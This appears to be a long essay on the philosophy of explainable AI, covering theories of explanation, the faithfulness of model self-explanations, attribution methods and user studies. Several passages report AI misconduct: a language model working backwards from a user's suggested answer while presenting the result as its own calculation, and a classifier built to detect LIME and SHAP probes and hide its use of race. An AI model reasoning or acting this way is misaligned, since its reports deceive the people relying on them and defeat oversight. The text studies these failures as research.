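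Other models don't seem to carry the 1 either. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix, a spring-shaped curve. As the numbers increase, the points move steadily along the helix while circling around it. If a full turn takes ten steps, 6 steps followed by 9 more end at the same angle as 5 steps, so the angle gives the last digit.

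The school method is a good answer for someone who wants to check the sum, and every step of it is correct arithmetic. But as far as the tracing shows, it is not what Claude did. The tracing covers only part of the network, so something like carrying might happen in the rest. The model's answers would not reveal the problem, since both methods give 95. Even a mistake might not reveal it. If the model estimated the sum as 88, it would answer 85, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry the 1.

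Anthropic found a worse mismatch when the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the suggestion to 0.8, since 0.8 × 5 = 4, then presented 0.8 as the cosine it had calculated. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's written steps changed to reach that answer. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

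### Changing what the reason mentions

Varying the user's suggestion is a test that anyone can run without looking inside the model. The tester changes something that the stated reason mentions or omits, and checks whether the output changes too.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, applied this idea to six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received a question and short profiles of several possible answers, chose one, and named something missing from the profile of a candidate it had rejected. One question asked which of two films, *The Hole* or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for rejecting another candidate, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death,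 the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change its choice.

So the stated reason was faithful in this case, but it was a poor one. The question was about two other films, so *The Hole in the Wall* was wrong whatever its profile contained.

Across 387 cases from three of the models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. That ratio counts only the cases in which one sentence changed the choice and the other did not. Rastogi's ratio, confidence interval and p-value are all consistent with 25 cases in which only the missing fact changed the choice and 7 in which only the irrelevant sentence did. In the other 355, the two sentences had the same effect. Supplying the fact that the explanation had cited as missing therefore seldom changed the choice when the irrelevant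 sentence did not. This doesn't make all 355 explanations unfaithful, because a model may have several grounds for rejecting a candidate and mention only one.

The effect did not clearly reappear in the other three models, where the sample may have been too small, or when the first three chose from six candidates instead of four. Rastogi's strongest result was that, with six candidates, an irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when it was added to the profile the model had criticised than when it was added to one the model had not mentioned. Some of what looks like a response to a reason may therefore be a response to any edit to that profile. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact that the model had called missing.

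Larger models seem to do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited an input to try to change their own prediction, and the researchers checked whether it changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This trend must level off, since five doublings would take a model from 40% to 100%, but it is a reason not to assume that today's largest models do as badly as Rastogi's small ones. A successful edit also proves only that one counterfactual is true, and the model might never mention other true ones.

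*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests a model's explanations by adding one word to a sentence. The model judges a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and then judges it again with "secretly" before "stayed". Its explanation counts as faithful if it mentions the added word when the judgement changed and omits the word when the judgement stayed the same. An explanation could therefore pass by mentioning the word, even if it misdescribed the word's effect. The test would also treat a word as having no influence if it made the model much less certain without changing its judgement.

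*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing tests do not suit self-explanations. One objection is that a model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, so a change after an edit may be due to chance. Rastogi addressed this by having the models always pick the most probable next token, and all 1,264 unedited repeats gave the original choice. The paper also points out that asking for an explanation may affect the decision itself. In a pilot for Rastogi's study, models were right 68.2% of the time when asked for a reason and 68.4% when not. This suggests that asking had little effect on accuracy, but the models could still have reached their answers differently.

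### A classifier that fooled LIME and SHAP

Attribution methods could be unfaithful well before language models began to explain themselves. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier to deceive LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on altered inputs, which often combine features in ways that real data does not. The classifier used race to decide about real defendants but switched to a harmless feature whenever an input looked artificial. The two methods then often reported the harmless feature as the most important.

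This was a deliberate trick, so it does not show how often these methods misdescribe ordinary models. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported a more routine problem in 2022: attribution methods often give conflicting results. Without a known right answer, it is hard to say which method is wrong.

Schuster and Boge have since proposed that a single method should explain relevantly similar cases consistently, and that different methods should then agree with one another. They include the first requirement because all the methods may agree on the same wrong explanation. Slack's classifier shows this risk because LIME and SHAP both rely on altered inputs and so share a weakness. Agreement is better evidence when the methods are likely to fail in different ways, as with an attribution and an experiment inside the network.

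### Whether an explanation has to be true

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for important decisions we should stop explaining opaque models and instead use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. Páez quotes her claim that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". An explanation that matched everything the original model computes would equal the original and make it unnecessary, so an explanation worth having must differ from the model somewhere.

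Like Rao's theorem, this argument applies only to surrogates that imitate a whole model, and a surrogate that is wrong somewhere may still be right about the case being explained. But Rudin's practical advice is sound where a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one. Räz accepts it for such cases and cites results suggesting that they are common with tabular data. He points out that where the readable model predicts less well, we lose accuracy about the world, which is another kind of truth.

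Critics such as Boris Babic and colleagues (2021) say that simplified explanations give people "ersatz understanding". In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) calls this the rationalization objection. LIME's weighted sum is not the calculation that a neural network performs, and it does not always give the same output as the network. The critics infer that LIME can't provide much understanding of the network. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the inference, because many successful scientific models also misrepresent what they describe.

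The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as if they took up no room and did not attract one another. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, it gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres, while the more accurate van der Waals equation gives 0.981. In a one-litre container, the figures are 24.6 and 22.1. The simpler law is fine for the larger container, but the pressure it gives for the smaller one is about 11% too high.

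Fleisher argues that such idealizations do more than simplify calculations. Setting the attraction between molecules to zero signals that it makes no important difference at ordinary pressures. Biologists who study why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, but they remove the effects of chance and let the biologists focus on the long-run advantage of sharing. In Fleisher's view, LIME does something similar when it gives unimportant features a weight of zero and uses only small changes to the input.

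The comparison works as long as people know which parts of the explanation are false. Physicists know that molecules attract one another, and roughly when this matters. A loan officer who sees a zero beside "race" cannot tell whether race made no difference to the model or made a small difference that LIME dropped. If someone built the model as Slack did, race might even have been the only factor in the decision. Fleisher does not defend every use of LIME. He thinks we should judge explanation models by the same evidence as scientific models, including how well they predict, and he allows that successful uses may be rare at present. He also says that when a lender justifies a refusal by giving the applicant a reason, that reason should be what drove the decision.

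Páez gives up factivity more openly. Borrowing a phrase from Catherine Elgin, he says that a surrogate need only be "true enough" of the model, meaning that it captures the functions its user cares about. A scientist may need a detailed map of causes, while someone else may manage with a small decision tree that includes a few spurious correlations. Páez judges understanding by successful use, so he considers a surrogate adequate if people can use it well.

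A surrogate's errors can be few but concentrated in one group. Suppose a surrogate decision tree matches a credit model's decisions to grant or refuse a loan on 9,800 of 10,000 applications, and all 200 mismatches fall among the 400 applicants who are self-employed. The bank may reasonably call the tree true enough for planning how much it will lend, but for self-employed applicants the tree matches the model only half the time, no better than a coin toss.

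According to Räz, this sort of compromise is hard to avoid because an explanation must be graspable and also rest on facts. Nobody can grasp the complete history of a model, and every simplification that makes it easier to grasp gives up some truth. Räz counts this loss of factivity as one of two threats to the objectivity of explanations. The other is dependence on the subject. If an explanation succeeds whenever a particular listener is satisfied, its success depends as much on the listener's mood or background as on the model. This threat is milder in science because a trained community decides what counts as graspable, although a community can also be wrong.

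Räz thinks neither threat can be removed completely, and asks that people at least label idealizations as such. He notes that the labels often disappear when later authors repeat an explanation. Labelling also requires somebody to know where the explanation departs from the model. Before Anthropic traced how Claude does arithmetic, nobody could have correctly labelled Claude's claim that it carries the 1.

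### A theory that only has to fit

In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues base a different approach on van Fraassen's view of science. They treat a black-box model as a scientist treats nature, by building a theory of how it behaves. The theory must agree with every output observed so far, predict further outputs well enough for its user, and be easy to revise. Among theories that meet these conditions, users may choose whichever suits them best.

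Their program, CoBoT, builds theories out of boxes. A box is a set of ranges, such as an income between £20,000 and £35,000 and a debt under £10,000, within which all the relevant observed inputs got the same output. CoBoT uses an attribution method to choose which features a box includes. When a new input falls into a box but gets a different output, the program splits the box and recombines the pieces to remove the conflict.

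In one trial, CoBoT built a theory of a small network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. After 1,671 observations, the theory had 72 boxes. On 626 new inputs, it agreed with the network 87% of the time, disagreed 2% of the time and had no box for the remaining 11%. CoBoT runs the network and the attribution method on each new input before it consults the boxes, so these figures do not measure how well a person could predict the network's output without access to it.

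The requirement to fit observed behaviour is a real constraint. Suppose CoBoT relied on LIME to study Slack's classifier. It would build boxes from the harmless feature, but real defendants with the same value of that feature would get different outputs, so the boxes would keep breaking up and the theory would predict new cases badly. A user would learn that something was wrong, but not that the classifier was using race.

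Inputs outside the observed range are a harder test. Suppose a lender's model has referred every applicant we have seen with an income between £20,000 and £35,000, and approved every one between £45,000 and £60,000. CoBoT's boxes stop at those values, so for an applicant who earns £90,000 it returns "Not Covered" instead of an explanation. This is the right response, because two models could make the same decision on every application so far and different decisions on hers. One might approve everyone above £45,000, while the other might refer everyone above £80,000 for a fraud check. Anchors, an older method that can produce rules with no upper limit, might apply its approval rule to her, which would be wrong for the second model.

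We can then run the model on her application and add the result to the theory. If CoBoT cannot merge her with a neighbouring box, it creates a box that contains only her. This box accounts for her result by repeating it, much like the derivations of a fact from itself that troubled Kitcher. Of the 72 boxes in the abalone theory, 17 contained a single observation.

For van Fraassen, an empirically adequate theory must be right about everything people could observe, including what they haven't yet observed. For a lender's model, that includes its output for an income of £90,000, even if nobody has tried that input. It arguably includes much of the model's inside as well, since engineers can read the weights and switch off units to see what happens. Van Fraassen could stay agnostic about atoms because he thought nobody could observe them, but an engineer who has the model's file doesn't have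 that reason to stay agnostic about its inside.

Müller and colleagues count fidelity to the model's internal reasoning as a pragmatic virtue, and say that the best attribution method is the most practical one. When they allowed up to four features per box, the abalone theory based on LIME had 13 boxes and agreed with the network on 98% of new inputs, while the one based on integrated gradients had 99 boxes and agreed on 84%. Those are good reasons to use the LIME theory, but which features the network relied on is a question of fact, and a shorter theory is at best weak evidence about that. The empiricist position is more reasonable for a customer who can only send inputs to a model and see the outputs.

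### Causes, reasons and training

Whether an explanation is true of a model also depends on what kind of fact it is meant to state. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves generally had snow behind them, and it learned to predict "wolf" from snow. If it labels a husky as a wolf, we can explain the mistake by citing units in the network that respond to snow, by saying that the classifier took the snow as its reason, or by pointing to the snow in the training photographs of wolves. Each answer assumes a different relevance relation, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

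Researchers need to experiment on the network itself to explain what causes its output. They can switch off the units that respond to snow and see whether "wolf" becomes less probable. If it does not, the units may detect snow without affecting the label, or other units may have the same effect on the label.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends answers that give reasons. A council that bans tall buildings explains the ban by citing its beliefs and aims, and nobody expects it to describe the councillors' brain activity. Zerilli follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that we can predict a chess program's moves by treating it as if it knew the rules and wanted to win. "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is an explanation of this form. Zerilli argues that such an explanation is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, provided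 it is brief and predicts the system's outputs at least as reliably as people's stated reasons predict what they do. It does not have to describe the calculation. The snow explanation, for example, is enough to show that the label was unjustified.

But an explanation can predict well and still cite the wrong reason, as one of Zerilli's own cases shows. A model estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending from their age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, but race is not an input. Zerilli says that citing race to explain a high score would be somewhat misleading, yet valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a high score to anyone with three or more convictions, and that 80 of 100 prisoners of one race and 20 of 100 of another have that many. Predicting scores from race would then be correct for 160 of the 200 prisoners.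 But if we changed the race on every prisoner's file and left the convictions alone, no score would change.

The correlation is worth knowing, especially for anyone who suspects that the scores are unfair. But a prisoner who wants to contest her score has to challenge the use of convictions, because deleting race from the files would not change her score. An explanation that gives reasons should therefore predict new cases, and changing the stated reason alone should change the output. For the husky, the second requirement can be tested by editing the snow out of the photograph and checking whether the output changes.

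Zerilli was writing about classifiers, and assumed that they have no ulterior motives that could make their reasons misleading. Language models put their reasons into words, and those words can be wrong without any motive to mislead. Claude misdescribed its arithmetic as carrying the 1, yet that explanation would pass a test of prediction on every sum it got right.

Sometimes the stated reason is faithful to the model, but people still do not know how to interpret it. Zerilli discusses a system that linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia. Doctors who took this at face value might have treated asthmatic patients as low-risk. The link probably arose because hospitals had treated the asthmatic patients in the training data more aggressively, which improved their chances. Neither an experiment inside the network nor a change to one patient's record could establish this. Developers would have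 to retrain the model on patients who had all received similar treatment and see whether asthma still lowered the predicted risk. They would need to do this several times, since two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ by chance, and each run is expensive for a large model.

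## Understanding as an ability, and what user studies show

Suppose a doctor learns that a model links asthma to recovery from pneumonia because asthmatic patients were treated more aggressively. She can predict that the model will underestimate the risk to an asthmatic patient who doesn't get that treatment, and she can overrule it. A colleague might accept the same explanation, repeat it correctly and still follow the model. Several philosophers who write about XAI hold that only the first doctor understands the model, because they take understanding to be an ability. Their view is called pragmatic, as van Fraassen's is, but he evaluates the answers themselves, while they evaluate what people can do with them. Experimenters can measure this ability, and some have used it to compare different kinds of explanation.

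### Success in use

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers have no clear goal until they know what it means to understand a model. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth knows why it is getting warmer. But if he has no idea what would happen to temperatures after an eruption the size of Krakatoa's, or if all human activity stopped, he does not understand why. To answer such questions, he needs some grasp of how the parts of the climate system depend on one another. Páez concludes that nobody can understand a single decision a model makes without some grasp of the whole model.

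He therefore prefers surrogate models to methods such as LIME and saliency maps, which he says give only *functional* understanding. Psychologists use this term for understanding what something does or is for, for instance that an alarm clock beeps because its owner set it for seven. *Mechanistic* understanding concerns parts and processes, such as the circuit that connects the buzzer to the battery. Páez worries that a person who knows only how a model's inputs relate to its outputs can't tell whether the relation will hold for new data.

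In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez discusses what understanding requires. The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski hold that we understand something if we can correctly infer what would have happened had things been different. De Regt emphasises the skill of using a theory to build models of particular cases. Páez adds that people can also show understanding by repairing a system, profiting from it or gaming it. Understanding requires success at such tasks, and anyone who can check the performance can judge it. For example, if a loan officer says that one fewer missed payment would change a refusal to a referral, we can run the model to check.

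Context determines how much success is enough to count as understanding. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the sun's gravity keeps the earth going round. We may credit the child with understanding the orbit in a classroom but not in a university seminar, where the standard is higher, even though the child can do the same things in both places.

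Páez rejects van Fraassen's theory because he thinks it gives explanation no objectivity. In that theory, context supplies the relevance relation. Páez also lets context set the standard for understanding, but whether a person meets that standard is a fact that others can check.

His preference for surrogates is harder to defend. A surrogate tree need not describe anything inside the model, so it too gives only functional understanding. If it is better than LIME, it must be because it covers more cases and so lets its user answer more what-if questions. That reason is closer to Kitcher's theory than to van Fraassen's.

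### Purposes and audiences

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give them information that lets them draw the inferences they need for a given purpose. They discuss a model that a Beijing hospital used to predict whether patients with brain injuries would regain consciousness. It was right in about 88% of cases in an outside test, and its developers said it had "good interpretability". By Nyrup and Robinson's standard, that claim means little until we know who has to interpret the model and for what purpose. They also cite a tool for detecting sepsis. The clinicians who used it wanted to know which data it used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it could support. They did not want to know what had caused a patient's sepsis, since the treatment would be the same.

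The people discussing whether a system is explainable decide what purpose the explanation should serve, and the audience need not share that purpose. In Nyrup and Robinson's example, Mo's fridge breaks and he wishes Jill were there, because she understands it. Whether he is right depends on her ability to repair the fridge, whether or not she wants to. Similarly, a regulator could say that a credit model is not explainable to applicants because they can't use the bank's letters to contest a refusal, even if most of them only want to know when to reapply.

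Van Fraassen's relevance relation could be almost anything, whereas in Nyrup and Robinson's account the purpose determines which information is relevant. This gives them a reply to Kitcher and Salmon's example about Paris. The fact that Paris is the capital of France does not help an engineer prevent the next conductor from warping, so for her purposes it explains nothing. But an astrologer with the bad purpose of writing convincing horoscopes needs the positions of the planets, and the definition excludes them only if we insist that his inferences are not competent. Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, now describe explanation as an interaction instead of a transfer of information. They say its quality depends on the participants' goals, tools and context as well as on properties such as faithfulness.

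Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, put the idea into a formula. An explanation $m$ is good to the extent that it improves what the listener does next:

$$\text{Goodness}(m) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid m)\,R(a) - \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid m)$ is the probability that she takes action $a$ after hearing the explanation, $\pi(a)$ is the probability without it, and $R(a)$ is how well the action turns out. Suppose an applicant can pay off debt or catch up on missed payments, and only catching up will get her a referral, which is worth 1. Without an explanation she chooses at random and can expect 0.5. If the explanation "because you missed two payments" leads her to catch up nine times out of ten, she can expect 0.9, so the explanation scores 0.4.

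The speaker often does not know what the listener has to decide. For such cases, Harding and colleagues imagine a game in which the listener picks one factor and wins a point whenever changing that factor alone could reverse the outcome. In the earlier lending example, the model declines an applicant rather than referring her when twice her number of missed payments exceeds her income in units of £10,000. Changing the number of missed payments can always reverse that result, so this factor scores 1, while debt scores 0 because changing it never can. Income can reverse the result only for people who have missed a payment, so it scores 0.6 if 60% of applicants have. Factors count as relevant in this ranking if the listener could use them to control the outcome, and nobody has to specify a relevance relation separately.

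In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) argues that we ought to use an XAI method if and only if it furthers the relevant end, which is determined by the topic and the person who needs the explanation. A loan applicant who asks why the bank refused her has no use for a detailed account of the model's internal processes, but she may need one if she is interested in machine learning and asks how the system works. Buchholz does not say what understanding is, and his argument works equally well if the end is knowledge or true belief. The applicant's approval does not settle whether a method furthers an end, because that is a question of fact.

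Buchholz uses "explanation" for whatever an XAI method produces and, unlike van Fraassen, does not try to define it. His rule does not rank a method that furthers the end a lot above one that furthers it a little. It can be applied only when someone has stated the end in enough detail, which he observes the General Data Protection Regulation does not do. The Court of Justice has since supplied some of that detail by holding that a person must be able to use the explanation to contest the decision.

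### Two meanings of "pragmatic"

Some writers call an account of explanation pragmatic because it values usefulness. Others use the word for a different claim, that explanation depends on context and audience. A historian who asks why a model refused someone a loan ten years ago may have a definite contrast in mind but no practical use for the answer. An applicant would find it useful to hear that another bank lends to people in her position, but this does not explain why her own bank refused her.

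*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) uses "pragmatic" in the first sense. Its "pragmatic evaluation" measures how useful clinicians think a model and its explanations are. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting Explainable AI in Context*, say that medical staff need an explanation of why a system is reliable and suited to its task. Such an explanation could help a doctor decide whether to use the system, but it would not necessarily explain why the system flagged a particular scan.

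The difference matters most when a useful explanation might describe the model incorrectly. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that recommends changing the dose of a medicine. SHAP might report +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. They propose that a language model should instead explain why the recommendation makes clinical sense for this patient. A nurse could probably do more with that, but the clinical reasons might have played no part in the recommendation. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to keep such explanations faithful. Their evidence, from work with six nurses and interviews with six AI experts, indicates what people say they need but not whether they would make better decisions.

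*Evaluating Explainability* (2026), a framework for medical imaging, avoids this confusion by assessing consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness separately.

Van Fraassen's theory is pragmatic chiefly in the second sense. An experiment that finds an explanation useless to its audience therefore does not refute him, since the explanation may still answer the question someone asked. If understanding is an ability, the experiment counts more directly against a claim that the explanation gives that audience understanding. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) also defines understanding in terms of abilities.

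### Predicting what a model will do

Most proposals for counterfactual explanations are not tested with users. Páez cites a 2021 survey by Mark Keane and colleagues, who found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating these methods included a user study.

Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested participants' ability to identify which factor had decided a system's advice and then to predict its advice in new situations. According to Páez, people who saw only counterfactuals did no better at either task than people who saw no explanation. People who saw rules got better at identifying the decisive factor but not at predicting new advice.

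Naming the decisive factor is close to answering a why-question about one case. Predicting new advice requires something more like one of Kitcher's patterns, which a person can fill in with new facts. The participants who saw rules had a pattern of sorts, but they could not use it well enough to improve their predictions. Kitcher could reply that his theory concerns which derivations explain, not how easily people learn to use them. That is a fair defence, but it means a designer can't assume that a unifying explanation will produce understanding.

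Saliency maps have also done poorly. Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) showed people saliency maps for an image classifier and found that the maps gave "very limited help" in predicting its output for new images. Someone who accepts van Fraassen's theory might have expected this, because a plain saliency map does not name a foil. But the result does not show that naming one would have helped.

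Counterfactuals do name an alternative outcome, and they have done better in other experiments. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People predicted more accurately with counterfactual explanations than with descriptions that explained nothing, but no more accurately than with causal explanations. Páez reports that an older study by Brian Lim and colleagues (2009) found that decision rules produced better understanding and more trust than counterfactuals.

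The philosopher Stefan Buijsman concludes from such results that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation. This would explain the mixed findings. "With £45,000 you would have got the loan" suggests a threshold, and a reader who guesses it correctly can predict other cases. If the threshold also depends on debt and employment, the same sentence may mislead her. Páez adds that these methods usually change one input and hold the others fixed, although the inputs are often connected in practice. An applicant who takes a better-paid job also restarts her employment record, so the new income may not get her the loan.

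The layout of an explanation can also matter. Johan Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave 51 graduate business students problems about credit scoring. The students answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with decision trees or written rules. A table and a tree can state the same rules, so they can support the same derivations and answer the same why-questions. Neither Kitcher nor van Fraassen gives a reason to prefer the table, but an account of understanding as an ability does.

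### Learning to choose without the model

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether a well-chosen foil helps. The researchers recruited 800 adults in the United States and analysed the results of 628. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for each of a series of fictional people, such as Natalie, who is 62 and inactive, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor and group activities. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone.

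To predict what a participant would probably choose, the researchers fitted a scoring rule to other laypeople's choices. They fitted a second rule to an exercise scientist's choices. For Natalie, the AI recommended pilates, while most laypeople would pick resistance training. The program subtracted one exercise's score from the other's, feature by feature, as we did with the lender's scores, and GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences. The contrastive explanation was that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and the option of doing it indoors.

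| Help during the 14 questions | Correct answers afterwards, working alone | Wrong AI suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted lay choice | 47% | 58% |

The scores in the middle column are adjusted for how well people did at the start. The group that saw contrasts with the predicted choice later scored 8 percentage points (0.4 of a question out of five) higher than the one-sided group, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.35). The contrast group's advantage over people who had no help was larger (*d* = 0.65). The one-sided group did not do significantly better than people who had no help (*d* = 0.30) after correction for multiple comparisons.

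This partly supports van Fraassen's view that an answer should fit the contrast the questioner has in mind. The contrastive explanations were also shorter and mentioned a second option, and either difference might have helped. Explanations with random foils shared this format and produced 41%, so most of the advantage over one-sided explanations seems to depend on choosing a good foil. But the difference between predicted and random foils was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.26, *p* = 0.09). Even a random exercise usually suited the fictional person in some way, which may have reduced the difference.

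Participants whose explanations used their own choice as the foil did no better than those whose explanations used a predicted one, even though a participant's own choice should be the best foil because nobody has to guess it. However, the first group saw explanations only after answering, and those who had already agreed with the AI got a one-sided explanation. Because both timing and content changed, the comparison does not isolate the value of the right foil.

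The experiment provides less evidence about Kitcher's standard. Participants had to apply what they had learned to new fictional people, so they must have learned something general. They may well have learned part of the expert's scoring rule, which covers every case with the same few features. But every group that had help saw explanations drawn from that rule, and the researchers did not compare more unifying explanations with less unifying ones.

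The study also tested how well people understood exercise, not how well they understood the AI, since nobody had to predict what the AI would recommend. The AI was a simulation that gave the expert rule's answer ten times out of 14 and a popular wrong answer, picked by the lay rule, the other four times. The program still used the expert's weights to find reasons for those four answers, so the reasons it gave were not what had produced them. People could learn from the explanations as a whole even though some were unfaithful.

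Neither kind of explanation helped people spot the AI's errors. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with AI help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. Over all 14 questions, the one-sided group got 58% right and the group with predicted contrasts got 56%. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 71%. The contrasts may have had little chance to help, because whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was also wrong.

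Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only within one session, on one task and with non-experts. The benefit also varied between people. Among participants given predicted contrasts, those who scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to weigh other views later got 52% right, and those who scored low got 42%.

### Feeling competent and being competent

After the tasks, participants rated how competent they felt. Across the groups that had AI help, these ratings did not correlate with how much people had learned. People who saw predicted contrasts learned more than those who saw one-sided explanations but did not feel significantly more competent. People whose own choices the AI criticised felt less competent than the one-sided group, though they learned at least as much on average.

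Ratings of trust and connection to the AI were also a poor guide. They rose with accuracy (*r* = 0.26), but also with how often people followed wrong suggestions (*r* = 0.22). The simplest interpretation is that people who liked the AI followed it more, whether or not it was right. Similarly, Warren and colleagues found that participants were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones and trusted them more, but were no better at predicting the system with them.

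These results count against any study that measures understanding by asking people whether they understand. They don't affect Kitcher's or van Fraassen's accounts, because neither treats a feeling of understanding as the test of an explanation. Anyone who adopts a pragmatic account because it suits the audience should be more careful, since audiences seem bad at judging which explanations have helped them.

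Working in a group might correct some of these mistakes or spread them. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2026) compared how people new to AI used explanations alone and in groups. Groups could pool their thinking but relied heavily on social dynamics. People could concentrate better when working alone, but they had nobody to discuss the explanations with.

### Explaining and the search for patterns

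Psychologists have also studied what happens when people produce explanations themselves. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo showed people eight robots, four called "glorps" and four called "drents". Body shape was an obvious clue but sorted only six of the eight correctly. The shape of their feet, a subtler clue, sorted all eight. Some participants had to explain why each robot belonged to its category, while others had to describe the robot. Those who explained were more likely to discover the rule about feet but remembered fewer details of individual robots than those who described.

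We would expect this if people who try to explain something look for a pattern that covers as many cases as possible. It is good evidence that Kitcher identified something people want from explanations, but it does not show that only unifying accounts explain. The experimenters had built a perfect rule into the robots, and van Fraassen could say that in that setting "Why is this one a glorp?" is a request for such a rule.

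The same habit can impair learning when the pattern has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder reported two experiments, one about artefacts and one about people, in which explaining had this effect. Participants who explained looked for a broad pattern and overgeneralised it.

Kitcher's theory does not endorse that mistake, since a rule stated without its exceptions is a false premise. But users of XAI don't always know where the exceptions are. In the earlier example, the surrogate tree's errors all fell among self-employed applicants. A loan officer explaining the model's decisions to herself may settle on the tree's main rule and pay less attention to the cases that don't fit. She might do better if someone asked her why the model had treated a particular self-employed applicant differently from an employee with the same income, but these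 experiments did not test that.

Williams and his colleagues studied people who constructed their own explanations, but XAI users usually receive explanations ready-made and may read them passively. People also do not always want the simplest pattern. Páez cites an experiment with 390 participants in which Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues questioned the idea that people accept a set of rules because it is simple. People can, however, accept a rule without understanding the model. To test whether the loan officer understands it, we would have to ask her to predict its decisions for a group of applicants that includes enough self-employed people to show whether she had noticed the exceptions.

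## Using the two standards together

A loan officer may be able to tell an applicant why the bank's model declined her application but be unable to predict what it will do with the next one. The officer can answer a why-question, which is the subject of van Fraassen's theory, but has no pattern that covers other cases, which is the subject of Kitcher's. Kitcher combined the two theories in a short section of his 1989 essay, though people often present them as rivals.

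### Kitcher's ideal why-questions

Kitcher thought van Fraassen had solved a real problem, but not the whole problem of explanation. People often explain things in a few words, and anyone who thinks explanations are arguments has to say how those words relate to an argument. Kitcher adapted his answer from the philosopher Peter Railton: the words give information about a complete explanation, which the speaker does not spell out and may not fully know.

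Kitcher keeps van Fraassen's ⟨P, X, R⟩ but restricts X and R. The members of the contrast class X must all differ in the same respect. X could contain "Sutton robbed the bank", "Sutton robbed the grocery store" and "Sutton robbed the church", because only the place changes. It could not also include "Babe Ruth hit more home runs than Hank Aaron".

The restriction on R matters more. In an *ideal* why-question, R holds between A and ⟨P, X⟩ just when A is a derivation in E(K), the set of derivations that best unifies the accepted beliefs K, and its conclusion is

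$$P \wedge \neg Q_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg Q_n$$

where the $Q$s are the other members of X. In an *actual* why-question, A only has to be part of such a derivation. For example, an ideal answer to "Why is this conductor warped rather than straight?" would derive its shape from the current, the magnetic field, the properties of the metal and the laws of physics. "A million amps went through it" supplies one of the premises.

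This answers Kitcher and Salmon's objection that van Fraassen's theory lets any truth explain any other. "Paris is the capital of France" no longer explains why the conductor is warped, because no derivation in the store leads from French geography to the shape of a piece of metal. Adding the premise "if Paris is the capital of France, this conductor is warped" makes a valid argument, but its pattern ("A; if A then B; therefore B") fits any two truths, so it has no stringency. However, this answer depends on Kitcher's definition of E(K). If Gijsbers is right that the definition cannot exclude derivations of a fact from itself, "It is warped because it is warped" still counts as an answer.

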